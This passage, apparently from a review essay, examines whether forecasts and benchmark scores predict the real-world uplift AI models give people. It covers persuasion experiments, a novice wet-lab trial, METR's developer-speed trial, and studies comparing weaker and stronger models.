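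Some conversations between people have lasting effects outside a survey. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested ten-minute doorstep conversations in which canvassers asked voters in South Florida to recall times when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, and support stayed higher after voters heard opposing arguments.

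This method is called deep canvassing. "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" tested it as one of eight strategies for models to use, and it did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive. A typed conversation with a machine may lack whatever makes the method work in person at people's doors. Or the method may produce smaller immediate changes that last longer, in which case developers who relied on immediate scores would wrongly reject it. A follow-up that compared the strategies after several months could distinguish between these explanations.

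### From one conversation to a population

Even a lasting effect reaches only people who have the conversation. Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 10 points, 40% of the change remains after a month, and 5% of the population takes part. The first two numbers are close to the results for GPT-4o, while the 5% is invented. Then

average shift = 10 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.2 points

The immediate survey result is 50 times as large. It was correct for the people in the experiment, but applying it to everyone would greatly overstate the effect on public opinion.

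The share of people exposed probably matters more than how persuasive the model is. Average effects in these experiments ranged from about 5 points for untrained people to an estimated 16 for the most persuasive AI, roughly a threefold difference. Exposure could plausibly range from 0.1% for a little-known campaign chatbot to 50% for a widely used product, a 500-fold difference. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations without being paid.

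Opposing messages reduce the shift further. If a rival campaign reaches 4% of the population with an equally persuasive model, and the effects simply cancel, the net shift is

10 × 0.40 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 0.04 points

0.2 might also be too low, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, and repeated conversations might renew an effect before it fades. If a popular chatbot consistently favoured one side and reached half the population, the same formula would give 2 points. A small shift can also decide a close election. If 0.2% of 10 million voters switched candidates, the margin would change by 40,000 votes. However, shifts on an opinion scale don't translate directly into votes, and people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may be harder or easier to persuade than survey participants.

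Small average effects also require very large samples to detect. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented but reasonable figure). A survey experiment would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. A field trial that offers conversations to the general public, with 5% accepting, would need about 350,000 per group for the same chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 points a month later. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce both numbers, but the field trial would still need far more people.

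A cheaper trial would randomize only people who had already started chatting without being paid to, and give half of them a conversation about something else. The trial would then need to detect an effect of 4 points after a month, which takes about 900 people per group. Together with separate data on how many people start such conversations, the result would replace all three assumptions in the formula with measurements from ordinary life.

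## How well did experts and participants forecast the trials?

Nobody has yet run the field trials that would show what AI persuasion does outside paid surveys. Researchers can still ask people to forecast the results of a trial that hasn't been run. A forecast is the cheapest proxy because it needs neither a benchmark nor participants. It is also easier to check than a benchmark score because it is in the same units as the trial's result. Researchers collected forecasts of both Active Site's laboratory trial and METR's 2025 developer trial from people who had not seen the results.

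### The laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how well people predict events and how to use their predictions. While the Active Site trial was running, the nonprofit asked FRI to find out what people expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the survey. It covered 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They forecast what share of novices would complete all three core tasks:

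| | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together (median) | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

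The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The trial's planners had assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, almost the same as the combined forecasts of the two expert groups. Hong and colleagues think the tasks may have been much harder for novices than expert advisers and pilot tests had suggested.

Forecasters could misjudge how well novices do in general or how much models help them. The virologists were furthest off on the first, expecting more than four times as many successes without models as the trial found. But they also expected the smallest relative gain from models. The superforecasters were nearly right about the control group, but they expected models to double the success rate. The control group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

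Whether these forecasts of the effect were wrong depends on the scale, as with the planners' assumption. Every forecast gain in the table is above the trial's interval in percentage points, though the superforecasters' 8 points is only just above the upper end of 6.9. When the effect is expressed as a ratio, all the forecasts are within the interval.

The ratios in the table are also crude because each divides one median by another, and the two may come from different people. The superforecasters and the combined experts both have a ratio of 2.0, yet the ratio for everyone together is 2.3. With only 17 virologists, the gap between 1.3 and 2.0 could easily be chance.

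The ranking of the groups is uncertain too. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, but none of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for people with models (p = 0.065). Most people guessed too high, so anyone who habitually guesses low would have looked skilled.

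Parry and colleagues also scored the forecasters on 12 questions about the trial. The 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None were virologists, though we would expect about three by chance. This is somewhat better evidence that a forecasting record helps more than knowledge of virology. But all 12 questions were about one trial, so a person who overrated novices would have got many of them wrong for the same reason.

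### The developer trial

For METR's trial, Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict how AI would change the time developers needed. The experts read a detailed description of the design, the software projects and the developers' experience with AI. The developers made their own forecasts for each task before starting, and estimated the overall effect after finishing.

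| Who | Predicted or estimated change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Trial result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

Every group got the direction of the effect wrong, and every estimate was far outside the trial's interval. The forecasts failed more clearly here than in the laboratory trial, where the results don't rule out the forecast ratios.

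The outside experts had some financial reason to be careful. Becker and colleagues paid each of them

payment = $50 × (1 − (true ratio − guessed ratio)²)

with a minimum of zero, where the ratio is the time without AI divided by the time with it. (About a third of the experts could earn up to $100.) Someone who predicted a 39% saving was guessing a ratio of 1.64, while the true ratio was 0.84, so they would have received about $18 of the possible $50.

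The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about how AI would change those times. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it.

### Could participants tell whether AI had helped?

The developers' estimate after the study is more surprising than their forecast, because by then they had done many tasks with AI and many without. The times they reported closely matched the screen recordings, so they weren't simply bad at keeping track of time. But they did each task only once, so a developer who fixed a bug in two hours with AI had to guess how long it would have taken without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the work seem faster.

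Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them rely on the same guess. In this trial, developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had raised it by 19%, so their estimate was too favourable by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). If the same factor applied to METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, who reported a median speed gain of 3 times, the real gain would be about 2 times. There is no reason to think it does apply, since it comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools. But the trial does suggest that a reported saving of 20% is weak evidence of any saving, and that only a much larger error could fully account for a reported gain of 3 times. Becker and colleagues concluded that researchers need field experiments and shouldn't rely only on expert forecasts or surveys of developers.

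Active Site's novices seem to have been harder to persuade. As the trial went on, those with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without became more convinced. Only the first group moved towards the trial's finding, so a survey about the value of AI could get quite different answers from users and non-users.

One possible reason the novices changed their minds and the developers didn't is that the novices got clearer feedback. A laboratory measurement showed them when their cells had died or their DNA was wrong, while the developers usually finished their tasks with or without AI. But the novices may have become too pessimistic, since models probably did help with cell culture.

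### Forecasts of other experiments

Forecasters also expect too much from treatments that have nothing to do with AI. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post planned or unfinished studies and other people predict the results. More than 4,700 people, by the site's count, made 53,298 forecasts on these projects, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts.

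On average, the forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects were larger. For example, forecasts that were always twice the true effect would still rank every study correctly. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that expertise in a study's field didn't improve accuracy. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. The virologists' poor forecasts in FRI's survey are therefore not unusual.

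Hong and colleagues cite this work to explain why fewer novices succeeded than they had expected, but it explains only part of the shortfall. DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding is about the effects of treatments, and Hong and colleagues also overestimated the success rate in Active Site's control group, which did not receive the treatment.

If forecasters usually expect too much, one can correct for it. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), for example, reports that behavioural scientists expected text messages to produce 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people, but the actual figure was 2.1. Shrinking their forecast to 0.47 times its size would have made it accurate.

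Applying the same factor to FRI's survey would reduce the expected gain from 15 points to 7, about the top of the trial's interval. For the developer trial, it would reduce the economists' predicted saving from 39% to 18%, which is still in the wrong direction because shrinking a forecast can't change its sign.

Language models can now make such forecasts more cheaply than a panel of experts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile.

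Most effects in these studies were small, so a small error is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Average squared error is a better measure. It was 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.040 for always predicting no effect, and 0.035 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' forecasts also exaggerated the differences between effects only slightly. For the three newest models, the actual effects differed on average by 86% to 90% as much as the forecasts did.

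A few papers accounted for much of the models' squared error. This matters for trials of AI, since both Active Site's and METR's results surprised most people. A proxy that fails mainly on surprising results is least useful when a trial would be most informative. Vivalt's results don't show how well models would forecast trials of AI, but researchers could test this by giving models the plans for such trials before the results come out.

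### The opposite error about test scores

Forecasters tend to underestimate how well models will do on tests. Before the Active Site trial, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent didn't expect a model to match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then had virologists take the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. Parry and colleagues also note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term.

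The same experts had estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team on the test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports that they estimated a risk of 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus, slightly lower than their estimate for the test score.

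The experts seem to have treated a high score on the test as at least as worrying as a very large real improvement in what amateurs can do. This is odd if the test matters mainly as a sign of what people could do with a model. But the difference between 1.25% and 1.5% is small, and an expert might reasonably think that a model with such a score would help trained scientists as well as amateurs. In the same study, company safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders brought the estimate for the influenza scenario down to 0.4%.

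FRI's later survey, for the Active Site trial, took place after o3 had matched the virologists. If people still believed the earlier estimate, the median risk estimate should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. The respondents were not the same group and may not have known about o3's score. The change in wording doesn't explain the lower number, though, because the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. An estimate of what people would believe if a model reached some score may therefore be a poor guide to what they believe once it has.

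Forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how much high-scoring models would help novices. In an estimate of when AI will let novices do dangerous laboratory work, these errors partly cancel out.

### How the result changed people's forecasts

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the Active Site result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

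This change is small compared with how much the forecasters had disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter at 1% or higher, 200 times as much. The range was narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so the trial may not have caused the narrowing. Forecasting the trial well also made little difference to views on risk. The median estimate of the 15 most accurate forecasters fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

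A modest change seems reasonable because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, tested only novices, and used models that newer ones have since replaced. But if a repeat found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%.

They changed their forecasts of laboratory success much more. Before the result, they had expected 27% of novices with mid-2025 models to complete the core tasks. Afterwards, they expected only 7% in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, so the forecasters agreed closely, though this range doesn't show how certain each of them was. The new forecasts may be too low, because the observed rate of 5.2% represents only four people who completed the tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. The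 forecasters may also have underestimated how fast models improve, as they did with the virology test.

Repeating the trial at the same size could not settle whether 7% was right, because 7% of a 77-person group would be five or six successes, and Active Site observed four.

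## Do models with higher scores give people more help?

The forecasters guessed that barely more novices would succeed with 2026 models than with 2025 ones. To test this, researchers have to change the model while keeping the task and the kind of people the same. Separate trials usually differ in model, task and participants, but a few experiments have randomly assigned people to weaker or stronger models. These experiments show whether a proxy that gets the size of an effect wrong can still track how the effect changes.

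### Translators with 13 models

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran one such experiment with translators. Merali ranked the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, rather than by test score. Models with more training compute generally score higher.

The 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text without AI, then five more with one of 13 models, except for a small control group that translated all six without AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned the translator a $2 bonus.

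People took an average of 414 seconds per text with a model and 601 without one, a saving of 31%. Grades were slightly higher with a model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people with models, a tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations). Earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, rose by 16.1%.

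The 12.3% comes from fitting a straight line to times in seconds. A second regression, on the logarithm of time, gives

exp(−0.0933) = 0.91

or 9% less time per tenfold increase, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 15%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the standard errors appear to treat one translator's five texts as the work of five different people.

Slower translators gained the most from increased compute. Merali split the group by how long each person had taken on the unaided text. A tenfold increase in compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time and the faster half 4.9%, which is not distinguishable from zero. Translation also suits language models unusually well, since a user can paste in the text and keep much of the output.

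### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) repeated the design with longer and more varied tasks. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, and nearly half had at least five years' experience. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on the Greek economy using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund. Participants earned $15, or $30 if expert graders gave them at least 5 out of 7.

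In the main result, each year of model progress cut the time by 8% (p ≈ 0.04). A tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 6%, but that estimate was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31, with an interval from 16% less time to 6% more).

The yearly figure is weaker evidence than it looks because of how it includes the control group. Merali dated each person's model by the number of months since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and gave people without AI a zero, as if they had used a model from that month. The fitted line would therefore slope downwards even if every model saved the same amount of time. The compute estimate leaves out the control group, so it is a cleaner test of whether better models help more. The paper also subtracts one estimate from the other to attribute 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms. Both estimates are so imprecise that the true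 split could be almost anything.

The results for quality are clearer. On analytical tasks, models working alone scored 0.51 grade points higher for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with a model, whichever model they had. The estimated change in their grades for each tenfold increase in the model's compute was −0.03 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.27, which excludes the 0.51 for models alone. Assisted work was better than what the weak models produced alone but worse than what the strongest models produced alone.

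Merali suggests that people stop once their work meets a fixed standard. But a grade of at least 5 would have earned a bonus that doubled their pay, and the average participant stopped short of that. Participants may have overestimated their work, or they may never have given the model the whole task, as may have happened with some doctors using GPT-4. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, or why translators' grades did rise with compute.

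AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and $0.34 a minute on agentic tasks, which require several steps with outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043).

Each year of progress appeared to cut the time taken by 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the figures are nearly the same, at 10.5% and 9.6%, so it is less clear that progress is slower on agentic work. Participants had only a text chatbot with limited tools, so the results are weak evidence about newer agents that can operate a spreadsheet themselves.

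### Other experiments that vary the model

The gap between two models' scores can shrink when people use them. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, into conversations and randomly assigned people to either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. GPT-4o led by 25 points when the models worked alone, by 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when people tried the question themselves first. People often left out part of the question, which gave GPT-4o less information, and they caught some of Llama's mistakes.

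The benchmark still ranked the two models correctly, but it did not predict well which questions people would get right. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy on the same question was only about 0.45.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models with 243 programmers, mostly students, who had 35 minutes for a series of short tasks. The larger version of the CodeLlama chatbot scored 19% higher than the smaller one on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and its users were 23% faster (95% interval 3% to 39%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were only another 8% faster (−11% to 25%). GPT-4o's users were no faster than GPT-3.5's, though the researchers added the GPT-4o group later and did not randomly assign programmers to it. Higher scores seem to have brought diminishing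 returns in speed, but the intervals for the first two gains overlap so much that those gains could have been equal.

Evidence from newer models also points to a positive but uncertain effect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to help them write a job-application message, invent funny acronyms and recreate a picture. The researchers told some people that their model was better or worse than it really was. This changed people's opinions of the model but not the measured quality of their work, so the gain from better models probably doesn't come from users' confidence in them. However, GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades agreed only modestly with those of human raters.

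| Task | Difference between models | Models alone | People with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10 times the compute | – | 12% less time; 0.25 grade points higher |
| Analytical office tasks | 10 times the compute | 0.51 grade points higher | No clear change in grade |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o instead of Llama-3.1-8b | 25 points higher | 5 to 9 points higher |
| Short coding tasks | GPT-3.5 instead of CodeLlama-34b | 85% higher score | 8% less time, not significant |
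| Writing and pictures | One tier up in the same family | – | 0.44 standard deviations better |

METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 also found that people worked faster with the newer model, and larger models tended to be more persuasive. Better models seem to help people more, but the additional help can be much smaller than the improvement in the model, and in one experiment there was none.

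Averages across the whole literature don't show AI helping people more over time. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combined 1,955 results and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. A 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found 0.64. The two collections contain different tasks and people, so the comparison can't show that newer AI helps less. Researchers need to hold the task fixed to find out whether the amount of help has changed.

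### How medicine would check

Medical statisticians have a standard way to test whether a surrogate endpoint tracks changes in the outcome. They gather trials that measured both, and plot one point for each trial. The horizontal position is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and the vertical position is its effect on the outcome. Then they fit a line, usually giving larger trials more weight:

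effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate

If the points lie close to the line, researchers can use it to predict the next trial's result from the surrogate alone. The trial-level figure is the share of the variation that the line explains, and it ranged from 3% to 85% for the breast cancer surrogates. The scatter around the line also indicates how large an effect on the surrogate must be before researchers can confidently predict any benefit to patients.

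For AI, each point could compare two models, with the difference in their benchmark scores on the horizontal axis and the difference in what people achieve with them on the vertical axis. The experiments in the table can't go on one chart like this because they use different benchmarks and measure seconds, grades or correct answers. Converting the results to standard deviations would put them on a common scale, but it would still mix different tasks, such as translating a paragraph and fixing code. The models also span several years, and the relationship may have changed in that time, as it did for colorectal cancer drugs.

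Each field also has too few trials to estimate the correlation between the two effects precisely. If five comparable trials showed a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 12 trials, the number in the breast cancer analysis, it would run from about 0.4 to 0.9. Biology has one sizeable laboratory trial of novices, and its participants could use any of several models, so it provides only one imprecise data point for all those models combined.

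Merali's second experiment comes closest to the medical chart because it used the same tasks for all 13 models. The trend in answer quality across models was flat. But that estimate is based on only 167 assisted answers to analytical tasks, about 13 per model, from one experiment with one kind of chatbot.

### Old trials and new models

Four frontier models launched while the Active Site trial ran, so its results applied to older models by the time it ended. The Oxford trial of medical advice tested 2024 models and appeared in a journal in 2026. To estimate how much current models help people, readers have to extrapolate from such trials, and the obvious guide is how much benchmark scores have risen since the tested models.

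The best argument for using scores is that ignoring them amounts to forecasting that uplift has stayed the same, whereas most of the experiments that vary the model find some gain. Righetti adds in his METR post that many benchmark scores seem highly correlated across fields. If models improve at many things together, a model that scores higher on one test is probably also better at skills the test doesn't cover. But the correlation also makes it hard to tell which skill helps users.

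The size of the gain is much harder to extrapolate than its direction. The best score on the Virology Capabilities Test has risen about 16 points, from o3's 44% to roughly 60%. In the MMLU experiment, between a fifth and just over a third of the gap between models remained when people used them. Applying those shares to the virology scores would imply that users' success rate rises by another 3 to 6 points, while the flat trend for office work would imply no gain. There is no particular reason to expect laboratory work to follow either pattern.

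Long extrapolations are riskier still. Merali's second paper assumes that the 8% yearly saving continues, and estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, compared with 6.9% in the first paper. But the interval around the yearly saving runs from about 0.5% to 15%, so the total saving after five years could be from 3% to 55%.

The 20% figure also depends on a claim that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%. That percentage uses a baseline of $0.69 from a regression, but the control group's raw average was $0.98. The unadjusted increase over that average was 50%, which would reduce the 20% to about 14%.

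Benchmark scores can't support an extrapolation once models reach the benchmark's ceiling. If two models both score 98%, their scores give no reason to expect that either will help people more, even if one is far better at harder work. Models are already close to the ceiling on METR's time-horizon tasks.

People also change how they use a model when it improves. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) took prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2, an image generator, and ran them on the newer DALL-E 3. The images improved, but a substantial share of the full gain came from people adapting their prompts to the new model. Tests that give 2026 models the novices' old laboratory requests may therefore understate how much those models would help new users.

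### A trial every six months

In the METR post, Righetti proposes running benchmarks on every release and trials about twice a year, which would show what the benchmark scores meant for users. As an invented example, suppose a trial found an uplift of 5 points for users of a model scoring 50% and 8 points for users of one scoring 60%. A company could then estimate an uplift of about 9.5 points for a new model scoring 65%, and correct that estimate after the next trial. If decisions required constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as models come out.

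The proposal depends on companies being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which they can do if the model runs on their own servers. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails for releases a company can't reverse, such as models whose files anyone can download. It also fails if the stakes are too high to wait or the next trial is too far away. Safeguards can take months to build, so he wants companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed, and to consider in advance which results would trigger their use.

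Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, especially a shortage of people who can run operations well. The Active Site team had to design and pilot laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people. Righetti expects later trials to go faster, and suggests that AI companies could pool funds for them or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Trials of expert teams would be harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and work that could also help an attacker needs closer oversight.

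Sample size may be a bigger obstacle than he suggests. Adding a model is as easy as he says if everyone can use every model, as in the Active Site trial, but that design can't show how uplift differs between models, which requires a separate group for each one. At Active Site's success rates, detecting a near-doubling of the success rate required more than 300 people per group, so three models and a control group would require over 1,200 people, about eight times as many as the first trial had. Counting intermediate steps could reduce that number.

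Running two trials a year with one model each would take six years to produce 12 points for a chart like the one in medicine, and by then the oldest points would describe long-outdated models. Testing three models per trial would shorten this to two years, although models that share a control group don't provide fully independent points. Each trial should also include one model from the previous trial, because otherwise a change in the participants, or in what the control group can find online, could be mistaken for a change in the models. Developers would have to keep the older model available, and OpenAI has already retired the ChatGPT model from the Oxford trial.
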